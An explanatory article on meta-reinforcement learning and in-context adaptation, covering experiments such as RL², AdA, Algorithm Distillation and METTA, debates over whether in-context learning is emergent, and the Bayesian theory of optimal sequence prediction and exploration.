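# Meta-reinforcement learning and emergent in-context adaptation

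## How a trained network can improve at test time

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a neural network on many different tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. A network trained this way can improve at an unfamiliar task during use by drawing on what is in its input or memory, while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context adaptation. Large language models can also adapt in context, and the early ones could do so although nobody had written a training objective for it.

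In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, for example, the Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a simulated 3D world of uneven terrain and coloured shapes. They then stopped training and gave AdA games it had never seen. In one game, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One of the game's two hidden rules creates the cube when the right objects come together, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it.

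Given three attempts, with the world reset each time, AdA starts by trying combinations of objects and sometimes reaches the dead end. Once it finds the right pair, it collects those objects more directly on the next attempt and combines them sooner. An attempt in this world lasts 10 to 40 seconds, so three take at most two minutes. The team scored only the last attempt of each series, averaging over 50 repetitions, and that score rose with the number of attempts AdA was allowed. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a copy of AdA that was trained further on the test games.

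### What changes and what stays fixed

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew at each step to turn its input into an output. The version of AdA that played alone had 353 million weights. On the third attempt at Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's weights are the same as on the first, but its memory now holds a record of the two earlier attempts, which changes the activations that depend on it.

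An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward, which is a number the environment returns after an action. A policy that takes in only the present view gives the same probabilities whenever the view is the same. If it also takes in the history of the agent's actions and their results, it can play clumsily at the start of that history and competently later on, without any change to the weights.

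A recurrent network stores the history in a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each step from the old state and the new input. Everything it keeps from the past has to fit into that list. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can access the earlier inputs themselves through a mechanism called attention, as far back as its context window reaches. In AdA's world, the Adaptive Agents Team found that a plain recurrent network failed to adapt, and that adding an attention module to it recovered most of the transformer's performance. In both designs, clearing the memory also removes the adaptation.

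Some vocabulary for the structure of these experiments comes from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, one of the first agents trained to adapt. An episode is one attempt at a task. A trial is a series of episodes on the same task, with memory kept between them. (Usage varies. The AdA team swaps the two words, and some other papers write "episode" for what is a trial here.)

Training tasks are drawn from a task distribution, a range of tasks and their probabilities. A simple example is the bandit problem, in which an agent has a limited number of pulls on several levers that each pay out at an unknown rate. Each set of payout rates is one task, and the rule for drawing the rates defines the distribution. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of sorting animal pictures. Telling cats from dogs is one task and telling cats from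 horses is another, but both require the same higher-level skills of finding the animal and examining its shape. A fair test of adaptation therefore uses whole tasks that were held out of training, not just new pictures from the training tasks.

The network improves through two processes. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights across many tasks. The inner loop is the adaptation that then happens within a trial. Some meta-learning methods, such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, also change the weights in the inner loop, so they are not examples of in-context adaptation, which keeps the weights fixed.

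*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied this picture to text. It introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and called the model's inner loop "in-context learning" (ICL). ICL means using examples or other information in the input to do a task whose answer the weights alone do not determine. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from information stored in the weights during training. For example, a model can name the capital of France from its weights. If it is told that "blick" means red and "dax" means blue in an invented code, it has to use the context to give the code word for red.

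The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because ICL usually relies on stored knowledge too. A good answer after three examples may mean that the model learned something from them, or only that it recognized a task it already knew. Brown and colleagues deliberately left that question open when they chose the term.

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is adaptation driven by the agent's own past actions and the rewards it received for them. AdA is an example. ICRL is harder than learning from given examples because the agent has to produce its own evidence and may have to give up reward to get it. A related term from the safety literature is mesa-optimiser, which means a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process towards some objective. A network that adapts in context may or may not be a mesa-optimiser.

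### Three training routes

Networks have come to adapt in context by three routes, which differ in what the training objective pays for.

One is reinforcement learning on whole trials. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of a single episode,

$$J_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\, r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. Meta-RL adds up the episodes of a trial. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, who apply the method to language models, write it as

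$$J_{\text{trial}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n} \sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\, r_t^{(n)}\right],$$

where $n$ counts the episodes and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ discounts later episodes against earlier ones.

The extra sum changes which actions are worth taking. Suppose a detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 in this episode but reveals something that increases its reward by 0.5 in the next. Under the single-episode objective, training will discourage the detour. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at 0.6, the default that Jiang and colleagues use, the later gain counts for 0.3, so the detour has a net gain of 0.1. Training now favours it, provided the agent has memory that carries the discovery into the next episode. This is trained-for adaptation, because the objective rewards it by design.

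A second route is to train a network to imitate learning histories. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved its full history on each, from the poor early episodes to the good late ones. In one task, the agent has to find a goal it cannot see in a dark room, a grid of nine by nine squares. A history from that room begins with wandering and ends with the agent heading for the goal. The researchers then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, the transformer has to predict slightly better play than its context shows in order to predict the next actions well. When it is put into a new room and given its own history, it still predicts slightly better play, and so its performance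 improves.

This account implies two conditions for distilled adaptation, which a model acquires by imitating records of another learner. The context must span several episodes, or it will show no improvement to imitate. The records must also include the other learner's progress. Laskin and colleagues trained a comparison model in the same way on expert play alone, and it did poorly on bandit problems compared with the model trained on learning histories. An expert's record includes no mistakes that later play corrects, so it contains no example of improvement.

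The remaining route is training that is not designed to teach adaptation. The main example is ordinary sequence prediction, such as GPT-3's training to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The other is reinforcement learning on single episodes, in which each attempt starts with a clean memory and is rewarded separately. A network trained in either way may still improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task, even though its trainers did not score it on that improvement.

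This route is not always clearly distinct from the first, because a single episode can be long and involve information the agent has to discover. In Minesweeper, every click reveals something about the remaining cells, and a policy that uses this information will win more often. Single-episode reward therefore encourages adaptation within the episode, but not carrying information into the next one.

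### Three senses of "emergent"

Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly reproduce behaviours that researchers once had to engineer with special training schemes. Such behaviours are usually called "emergent". Emergent adaptation is adaptation that the designers did not specify, but the term covers three different claims, which are worth separating for practical reasons. If the objective rewards adaptation, a developer can get an idea of what will appear from the objective and the task distribution, and can change either one. If the objective does not require adaptation, the developer cannot tell from a falling training loss whether it has appeared, and has to test for it separately.

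The weakest claim is that the adaptation was unplanned. GPT-3 is the usual example. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the model showed ICL without any specific effort by its makers to promote it through the objective or the data. But the label fits GPT-3 only loosely, since Brown and colleagues had seen signs of the ability in an earlier model and built GPT-3 partly to find out whether it would grow with size. Whether ICL counts as unplanned also depends on what the people training the model expect. A laboratory that repeated the same training run today would get much the same network, but would expect it to show ICL.

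A different claim is that the objective implies adaptation, rewarding it without naming it. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on bandit problems with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The objective was the sum of rewards and contained no term for learning. The trained network's activations carry out a second reinforcement learning procedure, which can differ sharply from the algorithm that trained the weights. The researchers say this procedure "emerges", though they wanted this result and had arranged the training to get it.

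A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argues that this learning should not be called emergent. An agent that cannot see which lever gives the highest reward must find out from the results of its pulls, so any good policy for the problem depends on that history, and a policy that depends on history in this way learns. By contrast, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, find it surprising that a network trained only to act well or to predict rewards behaves like a learning algorithm, though they find this unsurprising in a network trained to imitate one.

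The two reactions are compatible. The commenter is right that the objective calls for some dependence on history, and anyone amazed that the agent explores at all has overlooked this. But Wang, Chandra and Zhang are puzzled by which procedure the network will learn, how good it will be, and why training finds it, and the commenter's argument does not answer these questions.

The strongest claim is that the network could have minimised the objective without adapting. Showing this takes a purpose-built experiment, and Singh and colleagues designed one in which they trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image. The network had to predict the ninth image's label, which it could do in either of two ways. The eight always included examples of the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label, which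 is in-context learning (ICL). Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels, which is in-weights learning (IWL).

To test which strategy a network was using, the researchers gave it some sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only the context helps, and others without a matching example, where only memory helps. ICL appeared first, although the task didn't require it, and faded with much longer training. The objective alone cannot explain this, since both strategies satisfy it equally well. The explanation must come from something else, such as the statistics of the data or the course of training.

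Whether a network needs to adapt depends on the data as much as on the loss. If the labels were shuffled for every new sequence, memorising them would be useless, and minimising the same loss would require in-context learning. Researchers working on few-shot learning before GPT-3 deliberately shuffled labels in this way.

### Why next-token prediction is a hard case

It would be convenient to file language models under "unneeded", since their pretraining objective mentions only the next token. The trouble is that a model predicts later tokens better if it learns from earlier ones. The loss on a text is a sum over positions,

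$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} -\log P\left(x_\ell \mid x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}\right),$$

and every term after the first allows the model to use what came before.

A small example shows how this rewards adaptation. Each document records the tosses of one coin. In half of the documents the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, in the other half 10 per cent, and nothing at the start of a document identifies its coin. Before the first toss, the best prediction is even odds, and the uncertainty is one bit. If the first toss is heads, the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 90 per cent. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.68 bits. With more tosses it approaches 0.47 bits, the uncertainty that remains when the coin is known. The weights can store the fact that there are two coins but not which one produced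 the current document, so for a model that ignores the context, the uncertainty stays at one bit per toss.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If a model's predictions match the true distribution of its training text, its expected loss at each position equals the uncertainty that remains given the preceding tokens. If the source's statistics don't change over time, that uncertainty never increases as the context grows. They conclude that in-context learning follows from the training objective "rather than being an exotic emergent property". How much context helps depends on the data. Earlier flips of a coin with known bias don't help predict the next one. In a stream of zeros and ones whose only rule is that two ones never occur in a row, the previous symbol provides all the useful context.

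In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that training on any sequences in which context substantially improves prediction will produce some kind of in-context learning (ICL). They include working out which noun a pronoun refers to and repeating a cue after a delay. They measure ICL as lower loss on later tokens, and by that measure the training objective plainly implies ICL in language models.

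This definition is so wide that meeting it is little evidence of any particular skill. Loss can fall along a document because the model has picked up the topic or the author's style, which does not guarantee that it can infer a new rule from three examples. Riechers and colleagues also limit their claim to text like the training text, and to models that have come close to minimising the loss. The networks of Singh and colleagues show that a model can fit the broad definition while losing a specific skill. Their training loss kept falling as the ability to read new labels from the context disappeared.

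For a language model, the question therefore has to be asked separately for each skill. Brown and colleagues note that a single passage of training text sometimes repeats the same small task, such as correcting spellings or translating phrases. The training objective rewards learning the task from context when such passages are common and stored knowledge is not enough to predict them. If memorised answers would work equally well, the objective favours neither, and the skill, if it appears, is emergent in the strongest sense.

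## Experiments with agents trained to adapt

A network unsurprisingly learns to adapt when training scores it on whole trials, but how well it adapts and how far the adaptation generalizes are open questions. The earliest experiments used small problems for which statisticians had already found very good strategies, so researchers could compare a trained network with a near-optimal learner.

### How RL² works

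In RL², Duan and colleagues used one reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network that then acts as a second, faster one. A trial runs like this:

1. The program draws a task from the task distribution and clears the network's hidden state.
2. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that action earned, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
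3. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each possible next action.
4. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the hidden state does not.
5. After a set number of episodes the trial ends, and a new one starts from step 1 with a new task.

The outer loop uses a standard algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, to maximise the reward over the whole trial. Duan and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to minimising regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets while learning than it would with the best available strategy.

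The network needs the termination flag to distinguish a sudden return to the starting position from a consequence of its last action, and it needs the reward to distinguish good actions from bad ones. When Wang and colleagues, who built a very similar agent in the same year, removed only the reward input, their agent performed at chance on bandit problems.

### The bandit results and the imitation check

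For the bandit tests, Duan and colleagues drew each lever's payout rate at random between 0 and 1 and counted each pull as an episode. They compared RL² with several hand-designed strategies. UCB1 adds a bonus to a lever's average payout if the agent has seldom tried it. Thompson sampling draws a guess at each lever's payout rate from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the lever with the highest guess. The Gittins index scores each lever on its record so far and on the value of what further pulls might reveal. If play never ends and later rewards count for less, this strategy is Bayes-optimal, meaning it achieves the best expected result given a prior over tasks and the evidence so far.

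The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandit problems.

| Levers | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 levers and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly higher than the Gittins index. This is possible because the index is optimal for play without a fixed end, and the researchers had to approximate it. A network trained on trials of exactly 100 pulls can learn when exploring stops being worthwhile. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, though, RL² fell well short of the index, achieving about 88 per cent of its improvement over random play.

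The network may have fallen short because it was too small to keep track of 50 levers over 500 pulls, or it may have been large enough but training failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the choices made by following the Gittins index and used supervised learning to train the same network architecture to reproduce them. On test problems, the imitating network scored as well as the index.

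So the architecture can represent a good strategy, and lack of capacity cannot explain why RL² did worse. The difference lay in the training signal. Imitation supplies a target action at each of the 500 pulls, whereas reinforcement learning supplies only rewards, and the outer loop has to infer from noisy totals whether a speculative early pull was worthwhile by the end. Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer-loop algorithm was the bottleneck. Their check does not identify which part of the outer loop was responsible, and researchers cannot run it on most problems, because those have no excellent learner to imitate.

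The same pattern appeared on random Markov decision processes (MDPs), tasks in which actions change the agent's situation as well as earning reward. Each MDP had 10 states and 5 actions, and each episode lasted 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 on average, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7, against 1,973.9. Ten episodes allow only enough steps to try each combination of state and action about twice, and Duan and colleagues think RL² did well there because it had learned to stop exploring early. They again attribute its weaker result over 100 episodes to the outer loop, whose learning problem gets harder as trials get longer.

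The researchers also tested RL² in simulated mazes, where it had to find a target using only a first-person view. During training, it had two episodes in each maze. On new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. When the researchers let it continue for three more episodes, the averages were between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, so the agent kept most of its improvement but did not improve further. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

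RL² still has trouble with long trials when it uses a stronger network. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, rebuilt RL² with transformers and a newer training algorithm and tested it on the random MDPs. As they lengthened the trials, the rebuilt RL² eventually got worse relative to an ideal policy, while their own agent, RL³, kept improving. RL³ runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm alongside the network and feeds the network that algorithm's running estimates of what each action is worth.

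On a set of grid mazes, RL³ needed only 30 per cent of the training iterations to match RL². This fits Duan and colleagues' diagnosis, since the outer loop does not have to teach the network to compute the estimates. Bhatia and colleagues put more of the blame on sequence models, which they think handle very long histories badly. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

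### Learning the structure of the tasks

The levers in the RL² bandits are independent of one another. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a hidden regularity that a learner could exploit. After training, they froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested the network on new trials.

In one experiment, the payout rates of two levers always added up to 1, so evidence against one lever was evidence for the other. Networks trained on such pairs did about as well as the Gittins index and better than a network trained on unrelated levers. But they did worse than that network when tested on unrelated levers, because they had learned to assume that the two payout rates were linked.

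In another experiment, the agent could gain information by giving up immediate reward. It had eleven levers and five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount identifying the lever that gave 5. A first pull on one of the first ten levers earned 1.4 on average, and a first pull on the eleventh only 0.55. But an agent that started with the eleventh could earn 5 on each of its four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network learned to do this, while Thompson sampling and UCB did not use the information from the eleventh lever.

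The network could also change how fast it learned. Wang and colleagues trained it on levers whose payout rates shifted during a trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. Only the payouts indicated which kind of trial it was. They then fitted a textbook learning rule to the network's choices. The rule's learning rate, which sets how far each new payout moves the estimate, was higher in the fast-changing trials, where old evidence goes out of date sooner.

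Wang and colleagues adapted an animal psychology experiment that Harry Harlow ran in the 1940s. Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and swapped the objects' positions at random. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys could look under one object of a new pair and choose correctly from then on. Wang and colleagues showed their agent two photographs on a simulated screen and rewarded it for turning towards one of them. With photographs it had never seen in training, the agent guessed in the first round and chose correctly in every later one.

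Training did not produce this reliably. Even with the best settings, only 43 per cent of the training runs reached top performance, and the simple bandit results are averages over the best five of 100 settings. The experiments therefore establish what such training can produce, but are weaker evidence of how a typical run will turn out.

An agent's behaviour can also be misleading about the mechanism behind it. Wang and colleagues tested their agent on a task that neuroscientists use to detect planning. Its choices had the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. They note that a system can produce this pattern without planning if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and they suspect that their agent did so.

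DeepMind applied this line of work to the brain in 2018, when it introduced a paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. It proposed that dopamine teaches an animal the value of its past actions and also acts as the outer loop, training the prefrontal cortex to operate as a learning system of its own. On a version of Harlow's task, the model's accuracy improved over training in much the same way as the monkeys' had. But *How the brain learns to learn*, a post on the science blog NeuWrite West, points out that this resemblance does not show that the brain works this way. That would take evidence that dopamine signals to the prefrontal cortex are necessary for learning how to learn.

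### Scaling up the tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained AdA in a world far larger than any of these tasks, with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The team kept the basic method of RL² and scaled up nearly everything else. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, in trials of one to six episodes.

AdA's score improved with extra attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks. This gain did not come at the expense of the first attempt, since a comparison agent trained with only one episode per trial scored no better than AdA when both had a single attempt. The comparison does not measure how much that agent would have improved with more attempts.

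The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and tested both people and AdA on them. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people, especially over the first few attempts. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the result is better evidence of how fast each learned than of who played better.

Varying the length of the training trials gives more direct evidence that the training objective shapes the adaptation. AdA trained on at most six episodes per trial and stopped improving after about 13. When the team raised the training maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, the agent kept improving in trials that lasted more than half an hour. Longer training trials helped even with the old memory, while a longer memory alone did not help. RL² had shown the same dependence on a smaller scale in its maze experiments,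 where training trials lasted two episodes and the agent stopped improving at the second.

The agent also adapted much better when automatic methods picked training tasks at the edge of its current ability, since most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach it anything. One method favours tasks where the agent's last attempt suggests it still has a lot of reward to gain. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised scores as well, and raised them more for larger networks.

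Larger networks adapted better, and the improvement was greater on later attempts than on the first. But when trained from a random start, a network with 265 million parameters in its transformer did worse than one with 23 million. The team then trained the large network again, having it imitate a small one that had already learned to adapt for the first 4 billion steps, and it clearly overtook the small network. As in the Gittins check, the network had the capacity, but reinforcement learning from a random start failed to make use of it.

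### Copying a learner instead of rewarding one

If imitation can succeed where the outer loop struggles, one could do without reinforcement learning across tasks altogether. This is what Algorithm Distillation does. Laskin and colleagues trained their transformer on the saved histories of an ordinary learning algorithm, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

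where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action recorded at step $t$ of history $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation at that step, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is everything that came before.

This loss has no term for reward. The network sees rewards only as part of the history, and it is trained to predict the recorded action even when that action was a mistake. A network trained with RL² explores because exploring raised the total reward in its training trials, whereas a network trained by Algorithm Distillation explores because it imitates a learner that explored.

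The two methods performed similarly on tasks like those in training. In the dark-room tests, the transformer matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze with a hidden platform, it came within 13 per cent of that agent. One of the dark-room tests, Dark Key-to-Door, hides a key and a door in the room, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them and played nearly optimally on a set that was mostly new to it.

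The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the original algorithm, because of how Laskin and colleagues recorded the histories. In the dark rooms, the original algorithm ran 100 copies of its agent at once and pooled their experience, but each saved history follows only one copy. Each history therefore shows faster progress than the experience in it could have produced, and the transformer learned to improve at that faster pace. Keeping only every tenth episode of a single agent's history had a similar effect. The original algorithm still reached a slightly higher final score, with a separate set of weights for each task.

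The methods performed differently on a bandit problem with ten levers. The better payouts were under odd-numbered levers 95 per cent of the time in training and under even-numbered levers 95 per cent of the time in the test. RL² learned to solve the training problems but failed on the reversed ones. The transformer, which had been trained to copy histories of UCB, did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed problems.

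A likely reason is that training rewarded RL² for relying on the odd levers, just as Wang and colleagues' networks learned to rely on linked payouts. UCB doesn't distinguish between odd and even levers, and the network trained to imitate it seems to have learned enough of this behavior to rely less on the odd ones. Ignoring such patterns would be a disadvantage in the eleven-lever problem, where UCB missed the clue and a network that copied it would presumably miss it too. A network that copies a general-purpose learner thus takes on that learner's assumptions, while one rewarded for adapting learns assumptions that fit its training tasks. The evidence for the claim about copying is one small bandit experiment.

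### New memory designs on robot tasks

Some researchers have since applied whole-trial training to language models, while others have kept working with robots and mazes but changed the agent's memory. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs families of tasks such as pushing an object to a goal. Two versions of the benchmark, ML10 and ML45, test agents on task families that were absent from training. On these, the agent succeeded more than half of the time. It beat earlier methods, including RL², by up to about 40 percentage points.

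METTA is a borderline case of in-context adaptation because some of its weights change during use. Its memory within an episode is a small network whose weights it updates with a gradient step at every time step. When the episode ends, the agent discards those weights and keeps one summary of the episode, which it can use in later episodes. All its other weights stay fixed.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA without its gradient steps. This made little difference on ML10, so METTA's success on unfamiliar task families there hardly depends on changing weights. The steps did matter when the agent had to discover its goal. In a task where the arm must push an object to an unseen goal, the version without gradient steps still lagged behind the full version after 25 episodes.

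Only part of METTA's headline success rate comes from improvement over repeated attempts. In ML10 and ML45 the agent can see the coordinates of its goal, and it mainly has to work out which family of task it faces. When Najar and colleagues removed the summaries of earlier episodes, METTA still succeeded in about 30 per cent of held-out tasks on ML10. Remembering earlier attempts accounts for the rest.

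The maze experiment shows more about how METTA explores. The agent got a reward only on reaching the goal, so for long stretches the only useful information it had was where it had already looked. METTA covered 45 per cent of the maze on average, compared with 33 per cent for TrMRL, an earlier transformer agent. TrMRL visited exactly the same cells in consecutive attempts. METTA's consecutive attempts overlapped by 79 per cent, so it still repeated much of its search but used later attempts to look in new places.

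### Far from the training tasks

Meta-World's held-out families are new to the agent but use the same arm and the same set of actions. The changes in the other experiments are also modest. The larger mazes pose the same kind of task as the smaller ones, and the reversed bandit still has ten levers with fixed payout rates. Even so, when Duan and colleagues moved RL² from small mazes to large ones, the share of mazes in which its second route was no longer than its first fell from 91.7 to 71.4 per cent.

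Testing these agents on more held-out tasks of the same sort would not establish how they behave on a very different kind of task. The training objective is the average reward over the task distribution, so it does not depend on what the network does on tasks outside that distribution. Two agents with the same test score could behave quite differently on those tasks. A good average on held-out tasks is evidence about tasks drawn in the same way, and that evidence weakens as the tasks become less similar.

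AdA could handle some situations that were missing or rare in its training, but not others. Its training never included demonstrations, yet when another agent played the first attempt in its place, AdA used what it observed to do better afterwards than it did without the demonstration. But it failed a hand-designed task called Spacer Tool, which people could solve. The task requires using one object to move another, which AdA almost never encountered in training. The Adaptive Agents Team also showed AdA how people play some of the hand-designed tasks. This worked remarkably well on some of them, but it could not make up for what the training tasks had left out.

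## What theory predicts from the training objective

Theory can sometimes predict what the best possible network for a training objective would do before anyone trains it. For sequence prediction, this behavior can be derived exactly. The derivation explains how a network can draw conclusions from evidence in its context, and why training on prediction alone does not reward it for seeking evidence.

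### Prediction across many tasks

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the result for a network that predicts sequences from many tasks. Let $\theta$ stand for the task, $P(\theta)$ for its probability in training, and $x$ for a whole sequence of observations. The network gives each sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, and its loss is $-\log \pi(x)$. The average loss over tasks and sequences is

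$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\bigl[-\log \pi(x)\bigr] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x),$$

where $P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the sequence for someone who doesn't know the task. The task drops out because the network never sees it. The right-hand side equals the entropy of the data, which the network cannot change, plus a measure of mismatch between $P$ and $\pi$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The mismatch is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = P$. The best network therefore predicts each next symbol with

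$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior predictive. It averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the evidence so far.

A network can learn Bayesian prediction from its training sequences without having Bayes' rule programmed in. Some tasks produce a given ten-symbol opening more often than others, so among all training sequences with that opening, the share from each task is that task's probability given the opening. A network that learns how these sequences continue on average has therefore learned the posterior predictive.

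Suppose each sequence records the tosses of a new coin, whose chance of heads $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 7 heads and 3 tails, each possible $p$ has a weight proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$, and the chance of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^7(1-p)^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^7(1-p)^3\,dp}=\frac{7+1}{10+2}=\frac{8}{12}.$$

After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. For seven heads in ten tosses, this is 67 per cent, a little below the observed 70 because a fairer coin could also have produced seven heads by luck.

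A different set of training tasks would give a different answer. In the background section's example, the network is trained on two coins, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Seven heads and three tails favour the first coin by $9^4$, or 6,561, to 1, so the best prediction for the next toss is a chance of heads just under 90 per cent. The two networks make different predictions from the same ten tosses, and each prediction is the best one for the tasks that network was trained on.

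The derivation also implies that the best network's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that is given the task by at most $\log 1/P(\theta)$, however long the sequence, because $P(x)$ is at least $P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$. This limit is about ten bits for a task that makes up one in a thousand training sequences. It is higher for rarer tasks, and there is no such limit for a task that never appeared in training.

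Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise even if nobody designs a set of tasks. A network with finite memory that reads one endless stream of data must return to some memory state repeatedly. Each return acts as the start of a new sequence, and the condition of the source at that moment acts as the hidden task. They warn that developers then cannot easily control what the network learns to adapt to.

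### When gathering evidence pays

A model that predicts coin flips sees the outcomes regardless of its predictions, but an agent often has to act to get evidence. Training the agent to predict observations does not teach it which actions are worth taking.

Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, and another either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. An agent with a single pull should choose the known lever, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls, staying with the known lever earns 1.2. Starting with the unknown lever earns 2 if it pays. If it doesn't, the agent switches and earns 0.6, so the average is 1.3.

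Now let $g$ be the weight that the objective gives to the second pull. The two plans are worth

$$\text{explore first: } 0.5+0.8g, \qquad \text{stay with the known lever: } 0.6+0.6g,$$

so exploring pays only if $g$ is above 0.5. If each pull is an episode, $g$ is the discount between episodes from the background section. The default of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues use only just favours exploring, by 0.98 to 0.96.

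A perfect predictor's estimate of the unknown lever is as good as this agent's, both before and after the pull, but its loss doesn't favour pulling either lever. Training on prediction can teach a network to draw conclusions from evidence. The network will learn to seek evidence on purpose only if it is trained with a reward that counts the later benefit or copies behaviour that already seeks evidence.

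Ortega and colleagues describe training a network to imitate an expert who knows the task. The expert indicates the right action during training, and the network learns to predict that choice without knowing the task. In the two-lever problem, the expert would pull the unknown lever in half of the cases, so the best imitator uses Thompson sampling and starts with that lever half of the time.

The imitator earns an average of 1.225 over two pulls, more than it would by never exploring but less than the optimal 1.3. With only one pull, it still tries the unknown lever half the time and earns an average of 0.55 instead of 0.6. Its exploration comes from uncertainty about what the expert would do, so it doesn't depend on how many pulls remain. An expert who knows the best lever also never gives up reward for information, which is why Thompson sampling ignored the informative eleventh lever in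 the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Some exploration can appear without either source. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action in bandit problems with three levers, with no bonus for exploring. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best lever scores 1. The model scored 0.70 when each problem lasted 30 episodes on average, but only 0.04 when the problem changed after every episode. With a context of 32 tokens, it scored about zero.

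But when the researchers set the weight on later episodes to zero, the model explored about as well as before. This is consistent with the threshold of 0.5, because all three levers are unknown at the start and trying one sacrifices no expected immediate payout. If payout rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an untried lever has an expected payout of 0.5, and by the coin rule a lever that has failed on its only pull has an expected payout of 1/3. So even an agent that maximizes only its next expected payout will switch to an untried lever if its first pull fails.

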